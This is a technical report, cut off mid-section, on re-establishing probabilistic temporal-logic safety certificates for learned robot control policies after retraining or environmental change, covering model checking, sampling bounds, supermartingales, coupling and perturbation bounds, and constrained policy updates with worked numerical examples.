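# Renewing temporal-logic guarantees when policies and environments change

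## What does a temporal-logic certificate claim, and what does it assume?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time, for instance that a robot never hits a person or that a message eventually arrives. Computer scientists first used it to specify programs, and engineers now apply it to machines whose behaviour is partly learned. When chance plays a part, the useful guarantee is probabilistic, for example that a given controller meets a given requirement in a given environment at least 95% of the time. Algorithms for computing such probabilities date back to the 1980s, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), and were first developed to verify randomised algorithms.

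Unlike a randomised algorithm, a learned controller may change after someone has proved it correct. Its developers may retrain it, or it may go on learning in use. Its environment may also change as floors wear and traffic patterns shift. Somebody then has to decide how much of the old guarantee still holds. In this report, a certificate is a proof or a statistical finding that a policy in an environment satisfies a temporal property with at least a stated probability. Re-certification means establishing that guarantee again, in whole or in part, after the policy or the environment has changed.

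### Policies, environments and properties

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for example, a robot's position and battery level), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the process also includes a reward that defines the goal of the learning, but a certificate does not need one.

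A policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and let π(s) be the policy's action in s. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the robot moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′). This makes the system a Markov chain, a purely random process. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies a verification tool of that name to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, points out that this chain fully characterises the policy's observable behaviour. So a certificate is always about the closed-loop system, meaning the policy and the environment together. A new policy and a new environment pose the same kind of problem because either can change the chain.

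A run is the sequence of states the chain passes through, and a temporal property is a condition on runs. Three operators are enough here. "Always safe" holds of a run if every state in it is safe. "Eventually at the dock" holds if the robot is at the dock now or at some later step. "Carrying until at the dock" holds if the robot reaches the dock and carries its load in every state before then. Operators can also be nested, as in "always eventually at the office", which means that the robot keeps returning to the office forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must do this for each of two offices, must never enter the conference room while people are using it, and must visit the break room at least once.

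Each operator has a form bounded by a number of steps, called the horizon, H: "always safe for 100 steps", "at the dock within 50 steps", and "carrying until at the dock, with arrival within 50 steps". Besides setting deadlines, a bound makes it possible to tell from a recording up to step H whether the property is true or false. No finite recording can show that a robot will stay safe forever or that it will never reach the dock.

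Attaching a probability to a property turns it into a guarantee. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) does this with formulas such as P≥0.95(always safe for 100 steps). This formula holds in a chain if the total probability of the runs that stay safe for 100 steps, called the satisfaction probability, is at least 0.95.

This report's recurring example is a robot that must stay safe for 100 steps and, wherever it is, enters an unsafe state with probability p at each step. Its satisfaction probability is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 0.951 when p = 0.0005 and 0.905 when p = 0.001. The example is crude, since real hazards cluster in particular places, but it shows how small risks accumulate. Increasing the risk per step by 1 in 2,000 lowers the satisfaction probability by nearly five percentage points.

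### Three kinds of certificate

The most direct certificate is a probability computed on a model. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. Set x₀(s) to 1 for safe states, and keep every xₖ at 0 for unsafe ones. For a safe state,

xₖ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. A hundred rounds of this give the 100-step satisfaction probability from every state at once. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the output of model checking in this form, as a function of the state and the number of steps. For the robot, each round just multiplies by 1 − p. Properties with an unbounded horizon lead to a system of equations instead of a countdown.

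*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm, a widely used model checker for such processes. COOL-MC connects Storm to learned policies. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the successors of that action. Storm then computes the probability on the resulting chain.

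The answer is exact for the modelled chain, up to rounding. Computing it means solving for one unknown per state, and the number of states grows very quickly as the model gains detail. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states, but they credit the regularity of such protocols for making that feasible. A robot's environment, with furniture and people, is much less regular.

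Sampling avoids the state-space explosion. We run the system k times from its starting state and count the runs that satisfy the property. Each run is an independent trial with unknown success probability x, which we estimate by the observed fraction of successes, x̂. The danger is that x̂ overestimates x, so we need to control the probability that x̂ exceeds x by some error ε or more.

The derivation takes a few lines. For any s > 0, the event x̂ − x ≥ ε is the same as e^(sk(x̂ − x)) ≥ e^(skε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The runs are independent, so the mean of e^(sk(x̂ − x)) is a product of k factors, one per run, and a lemma of Hoeffding bounds each factor by e^(s²/8) for outcomes between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(k(s²/8 − sε)). The choice s = 4ε makes this smallest:

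P(x̂ − x ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The right-hand side must be at most δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence, so k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence, ln 20 is 2.9957 and 2ε² is 0.0008, so k must be at least 3,744.7, which rounds up to 3,745 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the two-sided version, which also guards against underestimates. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and would need 4,612 runs. A certificate can use the one-sided version because its guarantee still holds if the robot is safer than promised.

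Suppose the robot with p = 0.0005 succeeds at its true rate, in 3,562 of 3,745 runs. The observed fraction is 0.951, so after subtracting 0.02 the certificate supports a satisfaction probability of at least 0.931. This bound is loose because Hoeffding allows for as much variance as a fair coin has, and outcomes near certainty vary far less. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. Its one-sided form gives a lower bound of about 0.945 on the same data. The difference is larger when every run succeeds. Certifying a probability of 0.95 at 95% confidence then takes 59 runs with Clopper–Pearson and 600 with Hoeffding.

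The 95% describes the certification procedure, not any single result. Someone who repeats the procedure with fresh runs each time will issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty, but only if the statistics are right. Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence levels allow, often because they rely on a normal approximation that fails for some values of x. Sampling until the interval looks narrow enough also breaks the guarantee.

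A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state whose expected value falls, or at least does not rise, at each step. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, describe such functions as locally checkable proofs, meaning that a condition on single steps implies a statement about whole runs without the need to enumerate them.

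For the 100-step robot one can build the certificate by hand. Let V be 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, and treat a run as over once it turns unsafe. From a safe state the expected value of V at the next step is p, so with p = 0.0005 it creeps up by 0.0005 per step. To cancel the creep, add a countdown:

M = V + 0.0005 × (steps remaining).

From a safe state, M stays constant in expectation because V rises by 0.0005 and the countdown falls by 0.0005. M is never negative, starts at 0.05, and is at least 1 whenever the robot becomes unsafe. Ville's inequality implies that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 0.05 ever reaches 1 with probability at most 0.05. So the robot stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95 (the exact probability is 0.951).

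*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses the general form of this argument, in which the function may drift by a constant amount per step and the failure bound loosens as the horizon grows. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) gives a continuous-time counterpart whose bound holds for every starting state in a set. The functions are much harder to find for richer properties and unbounded horizons. Henzinger and colleagues automate the search when polynomial inequalities describe both the system and the controller, and they test their prototype on variants of a random walk, which are much simpler than a deployed robot.

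### What each certificate holds fixed

Henzinger and colleagues define the verification problem as proving that, under a given controller, the specification holds with at least the required probability from every initial state. A certificate is therefore a claim about a policy, an environment, a property, a set of starting states and a horizon. The horizon is strictly part of the property, but it is listed separately because people easily forget it. The robot that survives 100 steps with probability 0.951 survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.606, and over an unbounded horizon it eventually fails with probability 1.

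| | Computed probability | Bound from sampled runs | Supermartingale certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Its choice in every reachable state | The version that produced the runs | The version in the proof |
| Environment | Every transition probability in the model | Whatever produced the runs, unchanged throughout | Any environment in which the step conditions hold |
| Property | One formula | One formula that each sampled run can settle | The formula behind the step conditions |
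| Starting states | One state, or a separate value for each | The state or distribution from which the runs began | A whole set, with one bound |
| Horizon | Bounded or unbounded | Usually bounded | Bounded or unbounded |

The environment row matters most for what comes later. A computed probability holds for one chain with one set of transition probabilities. If p turns out to be 0.0004 instead of 0.0005, the old result applies only with a further argument, though an easy one in this case. Sampled runs need no explicit model, but the system sampled must be the system deployed, so 3,745 runs in a simulator certify only the simulator's behavior. The supermartingale certificate above depends on the environment only through an inequality, so the same proof covers every p up to 0.0005, but it does not cover larger values such as 0.0006.

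None of the three covers a policy or an environment that changes in ways the claim doesn't describe. One could model the change by adding the calendar date or the learner's weights to the state, but one would then need to know in advance how the date or the learning affects the probabilities.

### The fixed policy and the fixed world

Recent surveys suggest that verification research mostly leaves this problem aside. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers methods that certify a policy after training and before deployment. Its definition of verification against a temporal-logic formula takes a policy, a model, a set of initial states and the formula as inputs, with no input for a second policy or a later model. Most of the methods it compares verify less than this. These step-wise methods check whether the network can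 choose a bad action on inputs near a given state, without modelling what happens next. A policy can pass every such check and still fail over a long run as small errors compound. Only three entries in the survey's comparison table reason about several steps.

In the same survey, Marzari and colleagues write that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances, mismatched models and changing environments. They list this gap among the open challenges, along with the question of whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed-loop system or a set of possible environments.

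Manganaris and colleagues reach a similar verdict for robotics. They call the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Methods that propagate sets of reachable states through time need highly accurate, deterministic models, and have mostly succeeded in small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. These surveys cover research methods, so they are weaker evidence about what companies do with deployed machines. In *Physical AI*, a broader survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a skill may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and that newly trained weights require validation before release. Robot learning researchers are thus familiar with the need for re-certification, even if they are not familiar with temporal logic.

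Some methods weaken the assumption of a fixed, known environment but still make assumptions about it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues contrast the classical approach of checking a fixed model with newer uses, including mobile robots in offices and care homes whose software repeats the model checking as the map changes. This still assumes that the latest map is correct. Volk and colleagues show that Storm also handles interval models, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a stated range, but the true probabilities must still lie inside those ranges.

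### Unsupported certificates and false ones

If one of a certificate's assumptions no longer holds, the certificate is unsupported, but it may still be true. It is false only if the property now fails more often than the certificate allows. These two situations call for different responses.

The robot's certificate, computed at p = 0.0005, guarantees that it stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If new tyres cut p to 0.0001, the satisfaction probability rises to 0.990. The claim is still true, but the computation behind it no longer describes the robot. If floor wear instead raises p to 0.001, the satisfaction probability falls to 0.905 and the certificate is false. A certificate that promised only 0.90 would be unsupported after the same wear but still true, and would become false only at about p = 0.00105. The margin, which is the certified probability minus the required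 probability, determines how much p can rise before the certificate becomes false.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the two conditions can differ. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target and moves by 0.01 per step, forwards with probability 3/4 and backwards with probability 1/4. On average it gets 0.005 closer per step, which proves that it reaches the target with probability 1. The deployed robot then meets a hill between distances 7 and 3, steepest at 5, which raises the probability of slipping. Any slope violates the certificate's condition there, because the robot's average progress falls below 0.005 per step.

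If the hill adds less than 1/4 to the slip probability at its steepest point, the robot still makes progress on average everywhere and is certain to arrive. Between 1/4 and 3/4, the steep part pushes it back on average. It still arrives with probability 1, because it keeps returning to the foot of the hill and each attempt has some chance of getting over, but the wait may be enormous. At exactly 3/4, it always slips at distance 5 and never gets past. Any slope therefore removes the certificate's support, but the property holds until the added slip probability reaches 3/4. The paper's monitor tests the condition, so an alarm is evidence that the certificate has lost its support and does not necessarily mean that the property has failed.

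If all its assumptions hold, a certificate backed by a correct proof is true. A statistical certificate can still be false, because up to one in twenty of those issued at 95% confidence may be false through unlucky sampling. A certificate can also lack support from the start if the model was already wrong when the proof was done. Engineers call the difference between the simulated and the real world the sim-to-real gap, and it can exist without any later change to the policy or environment.

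Loss of support is often the easier condition to notice, at least for the policy, because developers know when they have installed new weights. They may not know when the environment has changed, and failures can be slow to reveal it. The robot completes ten safe runs in a row 61% of the time at p = 0.0005 and 37% of the time at p = 0.001, so an operator who sees ten safe runs learns very little about which value of p applies.

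## How much can the policy or the environment change before the guarantee fails?

A certificate whose original proof no longer applies can sometimes be reused without a new proof. If the new closed-loop system is close enough to the certified one, the old satisfaction probability, minus a correction, still holds. For a property with a horizon of H steps, the correction is easy to derive and grows at most linearly with H. If the property has no deadline, there may be no useful correction, however small the change.

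### Running the old and new systems side by side

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. If floor wear raises the robot's per-step risk of entering an unsafe state from 0.0005 to 0.001, its chance of staying safe falls by 0.0005. The absolute differences sum to 0.001, so the distance is 0.0005.

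Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions is at most ε. (Here ε is the size of a change, not a sampling error as before.) To compare the two systems, we couple them, which means we simulate them together and let them make the same move as often as possible. For each possible next state, we take the smaller of its old and new probabilities. These smaller values add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is at least 1 − ε. With probability equal to this sum, we draw one next state in proportion to the smaller values and give it to both systems. Otherwise, we draw a separate next state for each system from what remains of its own distribution. Each system still follows its own next-state distribution, and from a shared state the two move to different states with probability at most ε per step.

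If both start in the same state, they are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. While they are together they have produced the same run, so any property that depends only on the first H steps is true of both or false of both. The old and new satisfaction probabilities, x and x′, can therefore differ by no more than the probability of a separation:

|x − x′| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

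For the 100-step robot, ε = 0.0005 gives a bound of 0.0488 on the change in satisfaction probability. Someone who knows only that the new floor differs from the old one by at most 0.0005 per step can therefore replace the certified 0.951 with 0.902. The true probability falls from 0.9512 to 0.9048, a change of 0.0464.

The small gap arises because the bound counts every separation as a lost run, even though the old partner may still become unsafe later when the new robot becomes unsafe first. If the old robot had p = 0, this could not happen and the loss would be exactly 0.0488, so no better bound is possible from ε and H alone.

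The margin also determines how much change the bound allows. If the requirement is 0.90, the robot's margin is 0.0512 and the bound allows any change up to ε = 0.00053 per step. The certificate actually becomes false when p has risen by 0.00055. If the requirement is 0.95, the margin is only 0.0012 and the bound allows a change of only 0.000012, about one step in 82,000. The allowed change also shrinks as the horizon grows. A margin of 0.05 allows a change of 0.00051 per step over 100 steps but only 0.000051 over 1,000.

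### Splitting the change between policy and environment

The bound depends on the closed-loop system, but developers usually know about changes to the policy and the environment separately. Let the new policy's distribution over actions be within ε₁ of the old one in every state, and let the new environment's next-state distribution be within ε₂ of the old one for every state and action. We can then couple the two systems in two stages. They pick the same action except with probability at most ε₁, and after the same action they move to the same next state except with probability at most ε₂. Both stages succeed with probability at least (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂), so

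ε ≤ 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

So a team with a tolerance of 0.00053 could allow 0.0003 for retraining and 0.00023 for floor wear. The team can compute the policy's part in any given state by querying both networks, but must estimate the environment's part from data.

The split works badly for deterministic policies. If a network used to choose a speed of 0.50 metres per second in some state and now chooses 0.51, the two action distributions don't overlap, so ε₁ is 1, even though the robot ends up in almost the same place. Comparing the next-state distributions directly is better in such cases, but it requires a model of what each action does. Many training methods limit ratios of action probabilities instead of distances, and the next section covers those.

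### Rare states and harmless changes

The bound can be extremely loose because ε is the largest change in any state. Suppose the robot crosses a loading ramp in 1% of its runs, spending one step there each time, and wear on the ramp raises the risk of that step from 0.0005 to 0.1005. Then ε = 0.1 and the bound is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.99997, barely below the trivial bound of 1. The true change is at most 0.01, because 99% of runs never touch the ramp.

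The same coupling gives a better result if we keep track of where the systems can separate. Let ε(s) be the distance between the old and new next-state distributions in state s, and N(s) the expected number of times the old system is in s during the H steps. Until they separate, the new system is always where the old one is, so the probability that they separate in s is at most N(s) × ε(s). Hence

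|x − x′| ≤ Σ N(s) × ε(s),

summed over all states. For the ramp, this gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. It is convenient that N(s) refers to the old system, for which records already exist. If retraining makes the robot use the ramp more often, the extra risk is not missed, because the robot must first have chosen differently in some earlier state, and the sum includes that change. The drawback is that we need to know where the change happened and how large it is there.

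Counting visits does not help when a change does not affect the property. Suppose a new policy passes a table on the left where the old one passed it on the right, and both routes are equally safe. The two systems are certain to separate, so both bounds are at least 1, yet the satisfaction probability does not change.

### Properties with no deadline

As H grows, 1 − (1 − ε)^H approaches 1 for any ε above 0. This reflects a real discontinuity in the satisfaction probability, not a weakness of the proof. A robot with probability p of becoming unsafe at each step satisfies "always safe" with probability 1 if p = 0, but with probability 0 if p is positive, because it is then certain to become unsafe eventually.

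The jump matters more the longer the robot is in use. At p = 10⁻⁹, half of all robots are still safe after 693 million steps, or about 2.2 years of running continuously at ten steps per second. Over 100 steps, the same risk lowers the satisfaction probability by only one in ten million.

A small change can also make the long-run average payoff jump up. *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) gives an example with two states, with payoffs of 0 and 1 per step. If the system starts in the first state and never leaves, its long-run average payoff is 0. If it instead moves to the second state with probability 1/n per step and then stays there, the average is 1, however large n is.

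Both examples make a previously impossible transition possible, and Solan proves that a jump requires some transition to become possible or impossible. His theorem is about stochastic games, in which two players choose actions and chance determines the next state. A Markov chain is the special case where neither player has a choice. As long as the same transitions remain possible, the value of the game varies continuously with their probabilities.

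Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, turns this into a numerical bound. Let r be the largest relative change in any transition probability, meaning the larger of old/new and new/old, minus 1. For a chain with |S| states,

|x − x′| ≤ (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1.

The bound covers parity objectives, which can express every property in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic built from "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". Translating an LTL formula into a parity objective usually adds states to track how much of the formula a run has satisfied, and these states count towards |S|.

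Chatterjee also gives a version that replaces r with d/η, where d is the largest absolute change in any single transition probability and η is the smallest positive transition probability in the original model. This replacement is not quite valid because d/η can be smaller than r. If a probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, r is 1 but d/η may be only 0.5. Taking η as the smallest positive probability in either model fixes the problem. The continuity result still holds, because the difference between the two choices of η disappears as d goes to 0.

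Chatterjee assesses the bound using a random walk on the positions 0 to 2n that stops at either end. A fair walk starting in the middle ends at 0 with probability 1/2. If each step is biased towards 0 by a small ε, that probability rises by about nε, so the effect of a small change can grow with the number of states, as the bound allows. However, for n = 10 (21 states) and a bias of 0.001, the bound is 0.088, while the true change is 0.010. Counting visits gives a bound of 0.100, since the fair walk lasts 100 steps on average. This method works over an unbounded horizon here because every walk eventually stops, but the average duration grows as n², so Chatterjee's bound is better for larger n.

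The bound is close to useless for models of realistic size. With a million states and a smallest transition probability of 0.0005, keeping the correction below 0.01 requires that no transition probability change by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². No realistic amount of data could confirm that the changes are that small. The 100-step coupling bound allows a change of 0.0001 for the same correction, regardless of the number of states.

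The set of possible transitions may also change. Chatterjee argues that assuming it stays the same is often realistic, because designers typically know which variables a step can alter and lack only the exact probabilities. This seems right for a known hazard that slowly gets worse, but less so for a new obstacle or a retrained deterministic network. If the retrained network chooses a different action in even one state, that may be enough to add or remove a transition. Policies that give every action some positive probability avoid this problem with retraining.

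### What data cannot rule out

The same discontinuity limits what anyone can learn from samples. A common standard in learning theory is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that after a certain number of samples the learner's policy is, with high probability, close to the best possible. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

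*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that the LTL formulas with such a guarantee are exactly those whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a goal from a state with two actions. Each action has a small probability p of moving the agent and otherwise does nothing. One action can lead only to the goal and the other only to a dead end, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Always picking the right action reaches the goal with probability 1. But in N attempts, a learning agent sees either action take effect with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000 that is about 1%, and the other 99% of the time the agent has to guess. The result also holds for a learner that can sample any state and action at will, so better exploration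 doesn't help.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties such as "always safe". The proof uses two slightly different environments, chosen so that no policy is near-optimal in both. For any fixed number of samples, the difference can be made so small that the learner most likely sees the same data in either environment. The paper also shows that planning on a slightly wrong model can fail completely. In its example, however small the model's error, the best policy for the wrong model satisfies the safety property with probability 0 in the true model, where the best achievable probability is 1. Chatterjee's results rule this out when both models allow the same transitions and the error is small enough.

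The expression (1 − p)^N in the goal example is the coupling bound again. Two environments that differ by p per step produce the same N-step record with at least that probability. A difference too small to show up in N steps therefore has little effect on properties with a horizon much shorter than N, but it can completely change the probability of satisfying a property with no deadline.

These theorems are about finding a good policy, but certifying a given policy faces the same obstacle. Suppose the robot completes a million safe steps in a row. At 95% confidence, this rules out any per-step failure probability p above 0.000003, which is enough to certify 100 safe steps with probability at least 0.9997. For "always safe" without a deadline, the best lower bound on the probability from these data is 0, and it would still be 0 after a trillion safe steps.

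Extra assumptions can change this. If engineers knew that p was either 0 or at least 0.0001, about 30,000 safe steps would rule out p ≥ 0.0001 at 95% confidence and certify "always safe" forever. But the certificate would depend on an assumption that the same data can't test. Yang and colleagues cite work that makes assumptions about the environment as one response to their result. Another is to report a best-effort confidence interval, which in the worst case is so wide that it contains no information.

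### What deadlines and discounts give up

The most direct remedy is to give the property a deadline of H steps. The coupling bound then applies, and Yang and colleagues show that PAC learning becomes possible. However, the certificate does not cover anything after step H. If the robot stays in service for longer, someone must either certify a longer horizon, which tolerates less change, or accept that the later steps have no guarantee.

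Discounting gives later steps less weight instead of ignoring them. One way to picture it is to suppose that the robot's mission continues with probability γ before each step and otherwise ends, and that only what happens during the mission counts. The probability that the robot is safe throughout its mission is then

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 the mission lasts 99 steps on average. The value is 1 at p = 0, 0.953 at p = 0.0005 and 0.910 at p = 0.001, so it no longer jumps at p = 0. A change of ε per step alters the probability by at most γε/(1 − γ), which can be proved by coupling the two systems until the mission ends. Alur and colleagues cite the simulation lemma, an earlier theorem that establishes this kind of robustness for discounted rewards in general.

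Discounting reduces sensitivity to late events. A robot that is certain to become unsafe at step 1,000 still has a discounted safety of 0.99996 at γ = 0.99, because so few missions last that long. Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy has a 0.001 chance of reaching the dock at each step, and so is certain to arrive eventually, while another arrives at the first step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never does. The first policy is better without discounting (1 to 0.5), but the second is better with γ = 0.99 (0.495 to 0.090).

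Moving γ closer to 1 eventually restores the right order, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some environments, no single choice of discounted rewards picks out the best policies for reaching a goal under all possible transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on the whole history. A discounted certificate is therefore best read as a statement about missions of random length, not as an approximation of "always".

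Deadlines and discounts work for a similar reason. Under either, two runs that agree for long enough receive nearly the same score, whatever happens afterwards. This is a form of continuity, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that a computable version of it is enough for PAC learning.

### Condition numbers

All the bounds so far are cautious because they allow for every change doing as much damage as it can. When the set of possible transitions stays the same, one can instead calculate how fast the satisfaction probability changes as the transition probabilities change. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) does this for properties of the form "stay in permitted states until reaching the goal". It computes a condition number, which is the rate of change in the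 worst direction. The paper measures distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

Their formula is easier to interpret when rewritten. If one state's next-state distribution changes by a small total variation distance ε, the satisfaction probability changes by at most about

N × ε × (v_max − v_min).

N is the expected number of visits to that state before the run is settled, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest satisfaction probabilities among its possible next states. N × ε is the earlier visit-counting bound. The extra factor is 0 when all the next states have the same satisfaction probability, because a change at that state then makes no difference.

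One of Su and Rosenblum's test cases is a frog that hops between four rocks and should reach the fourth without landing on the third. Only its jump probabilities from the first rock change. The frog visits that rock 0.625 times on average, and its probability of success is 1 once it reaches the fourth rock and 0 once it lands on the third. For a total variation distance of 0.002, the formula predicts that the overall probability of success changes by at most 0.00125. Su and Rosenblum compare this with exact results for six changes of that size. Shifting 0.002 of probability from the third rock to the fourth produces the full 0.00125. Taking 0.001 from each of the first two rocks and giving 0.001 to each of the other two has no effect on the probability of success.

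These predictions are asymptotic, so they become accurate as the change shrinks to zero but are not guaranteed for a change of any particular size. The other test case is Zeroconf, a protocol in which a device picks its own network address and sends up to four messages to check whether the address is taken. A collision occurs only if the address is taken and all four exchanges fail. When Su and Rosenblum raise the failure rate of each exchange from 0.250 to 0.253, the probability of avoiding a collision falls by 0.000048, slightly more than the predicted maximum of 0.000047.

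That error is tiny, but the same mechanism can cause large ones. A collision requires four failures, so its probability grows roughly as the fourth power of the failure rate, and the slope at the old rate underestimates the risk at higher rates. For example, suppose a robot has two independent brakes and becomes unsafe only if both fail in the same step. If each brake fails with probability 0.001 per step, the robot stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.9999. If wear raises the failure rate to 0.05, the slope at the old rate predicts that the probability of staying safe falls by 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.22. Extrapolating from the slope is most dangerous for systems with backups, because they look insensitive to small changes when one failure is harmless.

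For the original 100-step robot, the slope overestimates the loss instead. The slope at p = 0.0005 predicts a loss of 0.0476 when p rises to 0.001, but the true loss is 0.0464. The curve (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ flattens as p increases, so the slope gives a safe estimate of the loss for any increase in p. Using a condition number in a certificate requires an argument like this or a limit on how much the slope can vary over the whole range of possible changes.

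The alternative is to work with the whole range from the start. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) computes a confidence interval for each uncertain parameter of a Markov chain and combines these into an interval for the property. That interval may be too wide to show whether a requirement is met. In one example, a web server handles requests successfully with a probability between 0.76 and 0.98, but the requirement is 0.92. The tool then collects more data, choosing which component to test next based on the cost of testing and how sensitive the result is to each parameter. If a sensitivity is somewhat wrong, the team wastes some tests, but the certificate still depends on the interval.

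## Can a policy be updated so that its old certificate still holds?

The bounds in the previous section give an upper limit on the damage a given change can do. A developer who retrains a policy has more control, because the training procedure can reject any update that might break the certificate. One way to do this is to limit how much the probability of any action may grow. Another is to confine the network's weights to a region in which every setting is safe.

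### Limiting how much an action's probability can grow

The probability of a run is a product. It starts with the probability of the starting state, and each step multiplies it by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the next state. Suppose the environment stays the same and the new policy never gives any action more than c times its old probability. Each of the H action probabilities in the product then grows by a factor of at most c, so the probability of the whole run grows by at most c^H. This is true of every run, so it is also true of all the runs that violate the property taken together:

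new violation probability ≤ c^H × old violation probability.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) prove this bound in *SPoRt* and build a training method on it. The bound applies to any temporal property that can be decided within H steps, and it doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. But it loosens quickly because c is raised to the power H. With H = 100, c = 1.01 multiplies the violation probability by up to 2.7, and c = 1.05 by up to 131. The 100-step robot becomes unsafe with probability 0.0488 under the old policy, so c = 1.01 gives a bound of 0.132, while c = 1.05 gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. To keep the bound below 0.10, no action's probability may grow by more than about 0.7%.

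The ratio bound is still lower than the coupling bound whenever it is below 1. If c is all we know about the new policy, its action distribution can be as far as 1 − 1/c from the old one in total variation distance. For c = 1.01, the coupling bound then adds 0.63 to the old policy's violation probability over 100 steps, while the ratio bound only multiplies that probability, which is small.

Both can be far too cautious. Suppose the robot becomes unsafe only by choosing one bad action, which the old policy picks with probability 0.0005 per step. With c = 1.05, the new policy can pick it with probability at most 0.000525, so the violation probability rises from 0.0488 to at most 0.0512. The bound allows it to rise by a factor of 131, because the bound is computed as if every action in the run could become 5% more likely, including the good actions, whose probability is already 0.9995 and can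 barely increase.

SPoRt starts from a base policy that developers have certified by sampling, using a formula that matches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It then trains a second network for speed or another goal. Before each action, it replaces the second network's action distribution with the closest one within the ratio limit, so the robot never acts on an uncertified distribution, even during training.

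Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a violation bound of 0.009. To keep the exponent small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the horizon to 21 steps. Even so, the bound reached 1 at about c = 1.25. At c = 1.12, where the bound was 0.1, successful runs were only 2.1% shorter than under the base policy.

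They also ran each new policy 1,000 times and computed a bound from those runs. It stayed near 0.025 from c = 1 to c = 1.25. At c = 1 the policy is the base policy itself, so the gap between 0.025 and 0.009 comes from having fewer runs, not from greater risk. For policies trained under the limit, the bound was still about 0.025 at c = 100, where successful runs were 14% shorter. So 1,000 test runs showed that these policies were much safer than the theorem could guarantee in advance.

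The ratio limit also needs a policy that chooses at random. A deterministic policy gives all actions but one probability 0, and no finite c allows an action's probability to rise from 0. The theorem also covers changes in the environment if the ratio of new to old transition probabilities has a known limit, but not if a previously impossible transition becomes possible.

### A box of safe weights

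The second approach avoids the exponent by working on the network's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weight settings that contains the current weights and in which every setting meets a given specification. Any update that ends inside this region therefore meets the specification, regardless of the new training data or the training algorithm.

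Finding the largest region of arbitrary shape is intractable, so the simplest version of the method uses a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Certifying a box requires knowing what the network can output for any weights inside it. Interval bound propagation computes this layer by layer, replacing each number in the network's calculation with an interval and tracking the lowest and highest possible results.

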